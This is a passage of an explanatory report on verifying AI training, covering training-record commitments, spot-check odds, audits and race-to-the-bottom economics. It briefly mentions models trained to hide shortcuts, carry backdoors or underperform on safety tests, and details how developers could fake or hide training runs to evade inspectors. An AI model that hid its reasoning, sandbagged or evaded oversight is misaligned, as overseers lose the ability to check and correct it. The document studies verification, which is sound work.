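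The effect largely disappeared when the two models did not share a base model. An inspector could therefore use a lineage test to show that this kind of transfer was possible, but not that it had happened. Reading the data would not help much either, because the numbers looked harmless.

### Unverifiable today, or unverifiable in principle?

A test that finds nothing may be too weak, or there may be nothing to find. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board published draft guidelines that call for testing whether AI models reveal personal data. Brännvall and colleagues complain that the draft does not explain how to validate such tests. They want testers to try each test first on cases where the answer is known, and to report its detection limit. If a test wrongly flags one record in 1,000, an inspector who runs it on 1,000 records is likely to get one flag even if the model reveals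 nothing, so a few genuine cases would not stand out.

The same standard would suit tests of training history. A regulator should not treat a clean result as meaningful unless it knows how often the test catches deliberately planted violations.

Better tests might eventually detect distillation, most hidden objectives or the use of a single document, because these practices can change which weights are likely to result. It is less clear whether tests could detect that a model's written reasoning was scored during training, since other kinds of training can also produce a model that hides its shortcuts. Some of these tests may remain too expensive for a long time, because a good reference model can cost about as much to train as the original. No test of the weights, however good, will show whether people consented to the use of their data or prove that one replaceable document was not used.

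| Training practice | What the weights alone can do | Is the limit permanent? |
|---|---|---|
| Using one document once | Neither confirm nor refute | Detecting use may improve; absence is unprovable in principle |
| Using a text many times | Confirm, if the model reproduces long passages | Absence is unprovable in principle |
| Using a large collection | Usually neither; matched unused documents and a close reference model can confirm it | Mostly practical; disclosure of the training recipe would help |
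| Filtering out a dangerous subject | Refute thorough filtering, if the model knows the subject well; support the claim, if it resists relearning | Partly practical |
| Building on another model's weights | Confirm, if the other model's weights are available; refute less securely | Mostly practical; the direction of descent needs other evidence |
| Training on another model's outputs | Usually neither | Practical, as far as anyone knows |
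| Training in a hidden objective | Sometimes confirm, never fully refute | Practical for many cases; permanent for some alterations |
| Scoring the written reasoning | Neither | Unknown |
| Exceeding a compute threshold | Neither; the file shows the model's size but not how long it trained | Rough estimates may improve; an exact count needs records |
| Getting consent, securing snapshots, reviewing reward code | Neither | Permanent; these can differ while the weights stay the same |

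## How could training be verified while it happens?

Much of a model's training history can't be determined from its finished weights, and Thudi and colleagues showed, by forging training logs, that a developer can later write a false history that matches those weights. This is much harder if the developer has to finalize its records as it trains, before it knows how the run will end or which parts an inspector will check.

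Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls the full record of a training run a training transcript. It contains the training data in order, the settings and random seed needed to repeat the run, and copies of the weights saved along the way. With a complete transcript, an inspector could repeat the whole run. But doing this for every model would take a government as much computing power as all the developers put together (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*), so practical schemes repeat only a small sample of the training.

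### Committing to the record

Suppose a developer divides a training run into 10,000 equal segments. At each boundary it saves the weights and the internal state of the training algorithm, and it records which data it used in each segment. It then computes a hash of each file, which is a short string derived from the file's contents. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. The developer sends the hashes to the regulator and keeps the files. Under this arrangement, which cryptographers call a commitment, the regulator can't reconstruct the model from the hashes, but the developer can no longer pass off a different file as the original.

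The regulator then picks some segments at random to check, and must not reveal its picks too early. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the verifier announces its picks after each pass through the data. Once the verifier has made as many picks as it said it would, the developer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run and can fake it without being caught.

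For each drawn segment, the developer hands over the starting weights, the data and the code. The regulator confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the training steps and compares its end weights with the recorded ones. The two rarely agree exactly, because the same calculation on a graphics chip can come out slightly differently each time. Nguyen and colleagues therefore measure

error = distance between the two sets of end weights ÷ distance the weights moved in the re-run

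An honest segment has an error close to 0. If the developer skipped a segment and recorded the same weights at its start and end, the error is 1. The regulator sets a tolerance between these values, based on how closely honest segments can be reproduced. This worked well for two of the three kinds of network in the experiments. For the third, an image classifier, the tolerance went as high as 0.84. One run with faked steps passed because the only suspicious segment drawn contained 35 genuine steps out of 50, and its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

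The regulator also has to check that each segment starts where the last one ended, and that the final weights are those of the model on sale. Otherwise a developer could submit proof of one training run and sell a model from another. The regulator needs only the hashes to check both.

### The odds of catching a violation

Suppose a fraction f of the segments break the rule, and the regulator checks k segments at random. Each check lands on an honest segment with a probability of about 1 − f, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − f)^k. If a re-run always exposes a bad segment, the chance of catching at least one is

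1 − (1 − f)^k

| Segments checked (k) | 10% of segments bad | 1% bad | 0.1% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 29 | 95% | 25% | 3% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

If a developer fakes a fraction f of its training run, a verifier needs roughly 3/f checks to have a 95% chance of detecting it. The length of the run hardly matters. When a tenth of the run is faked, 29 checks give that chance whether the run has a thousand segments or a million. Nguyen and colleagues tested ten checks on runs with a tenth faked. They expected at most 35% of these runs to pass, and 31–49% did, depending on the network.

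Checking a sample of training segments will miss most small violations. If a developer breaks the rule in one segment out of 10,000, a regulator that checks 300 will find it 3% of the time. One segment may be enough to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. Even in Nguyen and colleagues' much shorter runs, the chance of selecting a single altered segment was only 1.5–12%.

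The calculation also covers only the run that the developer declared. A company could train another model in secret. It could even train a hidden model on forbidden data and then train the declared model on the hidden model's outputs. Every segment of the declared run would pass, because the company would have reported that run accurately.

### From proof-of-learning to Training Witnesses

Re-running a sample began as a way to settle ownership disputes. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove that it had done the training, and companies that outsource training to be able to check the work. They argued that a thief who worked backwards from the finished weights to a convincing set of records would need at least as much computing as the original training, but later researchers found ways to forge the records with less.

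A developer that breaks a training rule is better equipped to deceive a regulator than a thief would be, because it has the true transcript and may be willing to pay double the cost of the run to disguise what it did. Shavit defined this harder problem in 2023 but did not solve it, and thought reliable solutions might be a long way off. Even imperfect tests might deter cheating, though, because the developer has to commit to its transcript without knowing which tests the regulator will use.

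Choi and colleagues proposed a scheme that blocks the kind of forging Thudi and colleagues described. A hash of the dataset determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later replaces one document in its account of the training data, the whole order changes and the saved weights no longer match.

The researchers also found a test that takes little compute and needs no re-running. For a short time, a language model fits its latest training data better than older data, so the weights saved after a segment should fit that segment's documents unusually well. Testing 1% of the documents in every segment takes about 1.3% of the compute used for training. In experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the test detected saved weights that the researchers had made by blending two real sets, and it consistently distinguished honest segments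 from ones that had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. The test can't prove how much data was missing, so the verifier would still have to re-run a suspicious segment.

The memory test can't find undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. Re-running segments of the training can find it, but only if the verifier picks the right segments, and a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected. The scheme also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the developer can't commit to the data in advance because the model produces much of it during training.

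The *Training Witnesses* system, which Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, is the most practical version so far. Saving all the weights after every update would be slow, so the system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the result. Liu and Sharma prove that tampered weights can match this small fingerprint only if many of them have changed, which makes the tampering easier to find in a spot check. The system also links the records in a chain, so altering one breaks the chain. The developer's own machines replay a random 1% of updates, and the verifier only checks the resulting certificate, which takes little computing power.

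Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest model on two graphics chips took at most 19% longer than usual and used at most 11% more memory. The system caught almost all attempts to add, remove or swap as much data as earlier research had found was enough to poison a model.

They also prove that an honest run always passes, and that the upper limit on a dishonest run's chance of passing falls as the number of invalid updates rises. For example, if replaying an invalid update always exposes it and each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, the chance that 300 invalid updates all escape is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Because the rate of checking is fixed, the number of invalid updates matters more than their share of the run. This helps the verifier in long runs, where even a small share is a large number.

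The certificate can also support a claim that the developer left a document out of the training data, which no test of the finished weights can prove. It contains fingerprints of every passage of a set length in the data, so a verifier can check the document for matches. But the fingerprints match only exact wording, so a paraphrase of the document would go unnoticed.

These guarantees depend on the developer being unable to forge or alter a small program that runs on its computers. Liu and Sharma protect the program by obscuring its code. They also describe a stricter version that uses cryptographic proofs instead but runs more slowly. Obscured code is probably good enough for their purpose, a public leaderboard of research models, but a government would want stronger protection before relying on the program to check a company with billions of dollars at stake.

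The tests were also far smaller than frontier training. Liu and Sharma used two chips, while a frontier run may use a hundred thousand, and nobody has shown that the overhead would stay as low at that scale. Nguyen and colleagues' networks were smaller still, with at most 500,000 weights. Their spot checks took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole procedure required 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources of retraining the model, mostly because the verifier trained its own reference model. No regulator could afford that for a frontier model. Choi and colleagues add that if a developer uses rare or very expensive hardware, the regulator may be unable to re-run even one segment.

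### Computing, data and methods

A company may need to prove how much computing power, which data or which methods it used, and each requires different evidence.

Computing is the easiest to check, because an inspector doesn't need to see the data or the code. The total is roughly

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of capacity for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. An inspector who knew only that the chips ran at between 30% and 50% of capacity would estimate 2.3 to 3.9 × 10^25 operations, which is precise enough to place the run above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26.

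But the inspector also has to know that the developer used no other chips. Shavit proposes that chips save a hash of the weights in their memory at random moments. Inspectors would then visit randomly chosen chips, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that accounts for each hash. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips secretly uses 314 of them for a year, which at full speed is enough for about 10^25 operations. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, 95% of the 314 will hold at least one from any given month. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 0.3% chance of exposing the secret run, and 771 inspections over the year give

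1 − (1 − 0.003)^771 ≈ 90%

A run the size of GPT-3's, about 30 times smaller, would require about 24,300 inspections of the company's chips a year. Hashes saved before a run crosses a legal threshold aren't evidence of a violation, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold. The scheme would also miss many chips that manufacturers sold before adding the necessary security features.

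Evidence about training data has to include the data itself, or at least fingerprints of it, and training has to be re-run to link that data to the weights. Someone then has to examine the data, and re-running the training can't establish whether the developer had permission to use it.

Training methods are harder to verify. Re-running can confirm that a developer used the code it declared, but an inspector still has to read the code to find out whether it obeys the rule. When Anthropic accidentally scored its models' written reasoning, for example, a re-run of the affected training would have reproduced the error and passed. In reinforcement learning, a verifier that replayed only the weight updates would also take the scores as given. To enforce a ban on scoring the reasoning, it would need to repeat the scoring too and check what text the reward code received.

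### Secrecy and secure hardware

Developers have good reason to resist these checks, because their data, weights and code are among their most valuable secrets. Shavit proposes running the checks on a small cluster of computers that both sides trust and that is cut off from outside networks. The developer would load its files there, and only the results of the agreed checks would leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing "a tall order" for rival states. A company and its own government might achieve it more easily.

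Training could also be verified with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that convinces a verifier that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of every training step from proofs of a single property of the training. One kind of property proof shows that a saved model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, and the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of training steps. This kind of proof would suit rules about a model's performance better than rules about how it is trained.

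In *OVIG* (2026), Liu and Sharma write that proving every training step still takes too much computation for routine use on large models. They cite a system that needs up to a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, 1/200 the size of their largest model. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), these proofs hide the data and the model but reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

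Special hardware might be able to verify training without revealing the procedure. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. This processor would use a secret key to sign statements about the chip's work, and the processors on many chips could combine their records into one statement, such as that a model took less than a stated amount of computing to train. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the key. The same hardware could confirm that a developer had used particular training techniques, or block a forbidden kind of training.

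Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to handle only simpler rules. They also think it would be very difficult to verify, without exposing private details, that a developer had not trained its model to underperform on safety tests. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

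### Inspectors, sensors and whistleblowers

Each of these methods has gaps, so some researchers would combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | Baker and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Reveals the most; technical problems remain, and insecure chips may need replacing |
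| Network taps | Devices compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | Could be added to existing chips; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings give the total computing; re-runs check the declared part | Could be added to existing chips; technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to use; success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
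| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents; success depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information themselves | May not need the other side's consent; hard for third parties to confirm |

Baker and colleagues think the verification layers that rely on people could give some assurance with relatively little preparation, but developers could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say most of the approaches they examined need years of work, though inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

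If three layers each had a 50% chance of missing a secret run, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only 12.5% of the time. But the failures may well be related. For example, a small, loyal team in an undeclared data centre would evade the interviews, the whistleblower programme and the network taps.

All six layers are meant for activity on the scale of thousands of chips running for months. Baker and colleagues expect that they could verify a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it. A ban on using one dangerous dataset, or on scoring a model's reasoning during a short stage of post-training, could therefore cover too little of the training to be enforced with these methods.

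### What an ordinary audit can establish

An auditor with legal access to a developer's offices could check a good deal without new technology. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists records that a developer can sign and tie to a particular model file, including dataset versions, training scripts, settings, chip type, start and end times, and a fingerprint of the training logs. A signature identifies who made a claim and which file it is about, so the developer can't easily change its account later. It doesn't establish that the claim was true, so someone still has to check that.

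The auditor can check how much computing power was used by comparing the training logs with cloud invoices, chip purchases and electricity bills. Some of these come from other companies, which makes them harder to fake. To check the data, the auditor can read licences, purchase contracts and consent forms. Access logs and interviews would help show whether the company protected the weights during training.

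Auditors can also find some faults in training methods by sampling. Anthropic's error affected about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. If those episodes were spread evenly, a random sample of 36 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one, by the same formula as before. An auditor who knew what to look for could have found the error without re-running any training.

An audit like this works best at catching mistakes and careless record-keeping. It is weaker against deliberate fraud, because an auditor can't sample a run that nobody wrote down. Hiding a run would usually require several people to keep quiet and several sets of records to match, and staff who feared prosecution might refuse. A government can punish people for falsifying records and compel witnesses in its own territory. Shavit adds that, as in a financial audit, refusing to cooperate would itself suggest guilt.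 A government has few of these powers over a developer abroad and would mostly see what the developer agreed to show.

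## Does unverifiable training produce a race to the bottom?

If a developer expects nobody to check how it trained a model, it may profit by ignoring a costly training rule. Some fear this would start a race to the bottom, in which customers fail to reward careful developers, rivals copy the careless ones, and governments relax their rules to keep developers from moving abroad. Each step depends on different conditions, and economists have tested similar predictions in other industries.

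### When does breaking a rule pay?

Suppose a company saves s by ignoring a training rule, and a regulator has a probability p of catching it and imposing a penalty F. A company that cares only about money will comply if

p × F ≥ s

If breaking a rule saves a developer $100 million and the penalty is $500 million, the chance of detection has to be at least 20% to deter the developer. If the chance is only 2%, the expected penalty is $10 million, and breaking the rule is worth $90 million on average. A government could restore deterrence by raising the penalty to $5 billion, but the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover reaches that level only for a company with an annual turnover of about $167 billion. A California fine of $1 million could not outweigh a larger saving even if detection were certain. Excluding a model from a large market might cost its developer more than any fine, but officials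 would still have to detect the breach.

The chance of detection depends heavily on where the developer is. An auditor with access to a company's records can find many training errors by checking a small sample. A regulator with only the finished weights of a foreign model might have almost no chance of finding the same errors, because weights preserve little of their training history. A domestic developer could therefore pay the full cost of complying with a rule while its foreign rival pays almost nothing.

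For many rules, though, s is small. Checking that the reward code can't see a model's written reasoning takes very little work, so even a slight risk of a modest fine should be enough to make a company comply. Careful training can also pay for itself, since a model that cheats on programming tasks is a worse product. But a rule that delayed a new model by several months could cost a company far more than $100 million. Companies should therefore have the strongest incentive to break rules that are both expensive to follow and hard to check.

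Companies don't know p exactly and may overestimate it. An employee may leak, and a scandal may add to F by driving away staff and customers. Some managers obey the law without doing this calculation.

### Customers who can't tell the difference

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. His main example was used cars, where sellers know much more about a car's faults than buyers do.

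Suppose a carefully trained model costs $90 per customer per year to supply, and a carelessly trained one costs $50. Customers would pay $100 for the first and $60 for the second, but can't tell them apart. If half the models on sale are careful, customers will pay no more than the average value, $80. Careful developers then lose at least $10 per customer and stop selling. Only careless models remain, at $60, even though customers would have paid $100 for a careful model that cost $90 to supply.

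With these numbers, careful developers can break even if they supply at least three-quarters of the market, because the average value is then $90 or more. But a developer chooses how to train, whereas a used car is already good or bad when its owner decides to sell it. Any developer that switches to careless training saves $40 per customer and still charges the same price, so even a market that began with only careful developers could unravel.

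Akerlof thought guarantees, brand names and licensing could prevent this. Brands may already help prevent it in AI by influencing recruits as well as customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that he asks new recruits who came because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice to please Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression of what recruits want.

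The lemons model also applies only if customers care about the hidden quality. They have good reason to care whether an AI model will deceive them, but much less reason to pay extra because its developer protected the weights from theft or got creators' consent to train on their work, since most of the benefit goes to other people. Disclosure alone would do little to make developers follow rules on security or consent, even if every customer could read and trust the training records.

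### Rivals in a hurry

Developers also compete to be first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. When µ is large, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

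The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which the model measures as enmity, e. Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't care who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth safety × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team wins 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

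safety × e / µ = 1/n, which gives safety = µ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

The paper gives formulas for two other cases, in which each team knows its own capability or every team knows everyone's. They produce these chances of disaster:

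| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These results come from a simplified game and are not forecasts. Surprisingly, the race is always safest when the teams know nothing about capability. If they know everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, so the leader takes more risk when the second team is close behind. Amodei told ChinaTalk something similar about the United States and China. He said that with a two-year lead, developers could perhaps spend six months on safety, but if the countries were evenly matched, there would be no good options.

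The information in the model is about how capable the teams are, whereas a training inspector checks what precautions they took, so the result is not an argument against verifying training. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take fewer risks than the race would otherwise lead them to, and such an agreement is much easier to keep if each side can check the other's precautions. But some kinds of verification would reveal capabilities as well as precautions. An inspector who published a developer's total computing power would also show its rivals how far ahead it was, so it may be better to report only whether the developer met the rule.

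The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* argued that developers need at least some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. The commenter also proposed adding a government regulator to the model. If the regulator could enforce a minimum safety level, no team could get ahead by going below it. If the regulator couldn't check whether teams complied, the minimum would hold back only the honest ones, the same problem as with a foreign developer whose records nobody can see.

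### Countries that compete for laboratories

A country that hosts an AI lab gets the jobs, the tax revenue and perhaps early access to the lab's models, while an accident caused by careless training could hurt people anywhere. That gives governments a reason to offer lax rules. Environmental economists have studied a close parallel, the pollution haven hypothesis, which predicts that polluting industries will move to countries with weak environmental laws.

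Early studies found little sign that environmental rules drove production abroad. Adam Jaffe and colleagues reviewed the evidence on American manufacturing in 1995 and found that the rules' effects on competitiveness were either small or too uncertain to measure. Later studies with better methods did find that some production moved. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008) found that American imports from Canada and Mexico grew most in the industries where pollution control costs had risen most. Rema Hanna (2010) estimated that amendments to the US Clean Air Act led the multinationals they affected to increase their foreign output by about 9%.

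Stricter rules in one country can push an industry into another and harm people there, as happened with battery recycling. After the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009, recycling of used car batteries shifted to Mexico. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that babies born near the Mexican plants weighed less after the shift.

These studies show that some companies move production to escape a rule, but not that governments respond by weakening their rules, which a race to the bottom also requires. Relocation is also limited, partly because the industries that spend most on controlling pollution tend to be the hardest to move, as Josh Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier found in 2005.

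A frontier training run is much easier to move than a steel mill, provided a suitable data centre exists. A company can rent chips abroad while its researchers stay in San Francisco, and send the finished weights home as a file. But only 30 countries have public cloud regions that offer the necessary kind of chip, and few of those could host a frontier run. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%.

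American company law is a better test of whether governments join in, because a company can incorporate in any state without moving its offices. Delaware has attracted most large public companies and earns a good deal of its revenue from them. William Cary, a former head of the US securities regulator, argued in 1974 that competition for incorporations had produced a race to the bottom, in which states favoured managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in companies governed by bad law, so managers would have a reason to choose good law.

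The evidence doesn't clearly favour either of them. Robert Daines (2001) found that Delaware companies were worth somewhat more than similar companies elsewhere, which supports Winter, but Guhan Subramanian (2004) found that the advantage had since faded. In 2024 Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas after a Delaware court struck down Elon Musk's pay package. Delaware's legislators were worried about more departures, and in March 2025 they made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a company's controlling owners. This looks much like what Cary predicted, though the law's supporters said it made the rules clearer.

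Winter's argument applies only partly to AI training. Customers can find out which country's law applies to a developer, and could pay less for any model from a country with lax rules. A strict home regulator that inspected training might then help its developers sell abroad. But customers can't see whether a developer obeyed the law, so developers in a country with strict rules and no inspections would have the same advantage until something went wrong.

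### When strict markets raise standards elsewhere

Competition between jurisdictions sometimes raises standards instead. David Vogel, in *Trading Up* (1995), called this the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Carmakers learned to build cleaner cars so they could sell in California, which made it easier for other states to adopt the same limits. Anu Bradford later described a similar "Brussels effect" for European rules on subjects such as privacy and chemicals.

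In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the idea to the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. They expected some multinational companies to sell EU-compliant AI products outside Europe too. This is more likely if the EU market is large, EU rules are strict and well written, and customers don't switch away when compliance raises prices. It is also more likely if separate versions are expensive, as they are under what the paper calls "early forking", when a developer has to change something fundamental early on and then maintain two products in parallel. They thought the effect was especially likely for requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

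Cost makes pre-training an excellent candidate for the Brussels effect. A rule about training data applies at the start of development, so a company that wanted to comply only in the strict market would need two frontier runs, and hardly any company wants to pay for that. But the Brussels effect also requires that products that break the rule be hard to sell in the strict market. This is easier to ensure for car exhaust, which a laboratory can measure, than for training data, because a model trained on forbidden data may look just like one that wasn't.

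Suppose careful training adds $100 million to a model's cost, a second training run costs $1 billion, and a company would lose $2 billion in profit by leaving Europe. The penalty for cheating is $500 million, as before.

| What the company does | Cost if cheating is always detected | Expected cost if the chance of detection is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Trains carefully and sells one model everywhere | $100 million | $100 million |
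| Trains a careful model for Europe and a careless one for other markets | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Leaves Europe | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Trains carelessly, claims to comply and sells one model everywhere | $500 million | $10 million |

Training a second version of a model is expensive, so a company releases the same one everywhere. This normally spreads strict rules, because when European regulators can check how a model was trained, the company trains it carefully and the whole world gets that model. If regulators can't check, the company trains carelessly, and everyone, including Europeans, gets a model trained in violation of European rules.

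Post-training is cheaper to split between markets. A developer can fine-tune one base model in two ways, or put different filters around the same weights, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A European rule about post-training might therefore change only the models offered in Europe, even if officials could verify compliance perfectly.

This suggests that the Brussels effect should be strongest for the documents that training rules require, because officials can see them. A company that has written a risk framework for the EU's code of practice will probably reuse much of it in California. The three state frontier laws are broadly consistent with this, since New York and Illinois followed California's design and made some of its duties stricter. But neither state hosts many frontier laboratories, so they risked less than California did by regulating. All three laws also mostly require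 disclosure, which costs a large developer little.

### Relocation threats and delayed releases

Developers have warned that strict rules would drive them away. During the 2024 dispute over California's SB 1047, OpenAI wrote that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, answered that moving would make no difference because the bill covered any developer doing business in California. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California, but their concern was that state officials might block the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. Such warnings are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of a race, though they may have influenced Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047.

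Copyright is the clearest case of governments using a training rule to attract developers. Japan in 2018 and Singapore in 2021 adopted broad exceptions that let companies copy protected works for computer analysis. In December 2024 the British government proposed its own exception, with an opt-out for authors, partly because it feared that developers were training their models in other countries. Musicians and writers objected fiercely, and ministers stopped calling it their preferred option. Governments evidently feel pressure to weaken their rules. A well-organised group that would lose from weaker rules can resist that pressure, but the people whom lax safety training would endanger are much more scattered.

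Several companies have also delayed products in Europe. Apple held back its AI features until 2025, but blamed European competition law, not rules on training. Meta's case is more relevant to training. In 2024 it withheld models that handle images as well as text from Europe, after regulators questioned its plan to train on Europeans' public posts. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, the licence gave companies and people based in the EU no right to use the models' weights. Meta began training on the posts the following month, after the Irish regulator accepted changes to how the company notified users and let them object.

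Meta may have worn regulators down in their dispute, or regulators may have won better safeguards. Either way, the dispute doesn't fit the theory of hidden training well. Meta had announced its plan publicly and stopped when regulators objected, even though outsiders would have struggled to tell from a finished model whether it had been trained on the posts.

The EU's decision in July 2026 to postpone most of its rules on high-risk systems looks more like the result of competition between governments, since European leaders had openly worried about falling behind the United States and China. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late. The EU kept its duties on frontier models and began enforcing them a few days later, even though some of them concern training and are hard to check. If the EU had been retreating from rules because it couldn't verify compliance,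 those duties would have been obvious ones to postpone.

### Weakened promises and calls to slow down

Frontier developers have loosened some of their safety commitments, citing competition as a reason. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if its safety measures weren't ready, arguing that pausing would do little good while others continued. Both changes are consistent with a race between companies, but they may have other explanations, such as a belief that the old commitments were badly designed or that the risks were easier to manage than expected.

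Staff at these companies describe the same pressure. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging Washington to support an international system that could slow AI development. The signatories wrote that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks worse, and called on developers to slow down.

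Companies would rush to release better models even if everyone could watch them train. The documented retreats are in published policies, whereas if secrecy were the main cause, developers would be expected to keep their visible promises and cut corners where nobody can look. Nobody has measured whether hidden precautions have declined faster than visible ones, and doing so would be hard because successful cheating leaves no public record.

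Secrecy makes a race harder to stop, since each side has to trust that the other has slowed down too. Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued in June 2026 that a slowdown would be harder to verify than traditional arms control, according to DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* (2026).

Some companies have slowed down alone, at least briefly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its model training, Axios reports. Anthropic went further in November 2026. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would voluntarily delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models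 more capable.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, but an index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from the announcement.

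Still, the commentary accepts that Anthropic probably did change something. In October the company told prospective investors that it was delaying pre-training by more than a month, and that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In the earlier inequality, securities law made F large if Anthropic lied about its training, even though no AI regulator was checking.

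A short delay doesn't necessarily mean slower progress overall. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) covered an estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as it had a year earlier. A company can give up some of its lead to take a precaution and still speed up. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks a slowdown within the United States would not be nearly enough. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to reach an agreement.

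### The lawsuit over slowing down together

Companies that fear losing a race might agree to slow down together, but competition law makes that risky. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the threat of antitrust scrutiny could discourage joint safety testing and information sharing, even when they would clearly do good.

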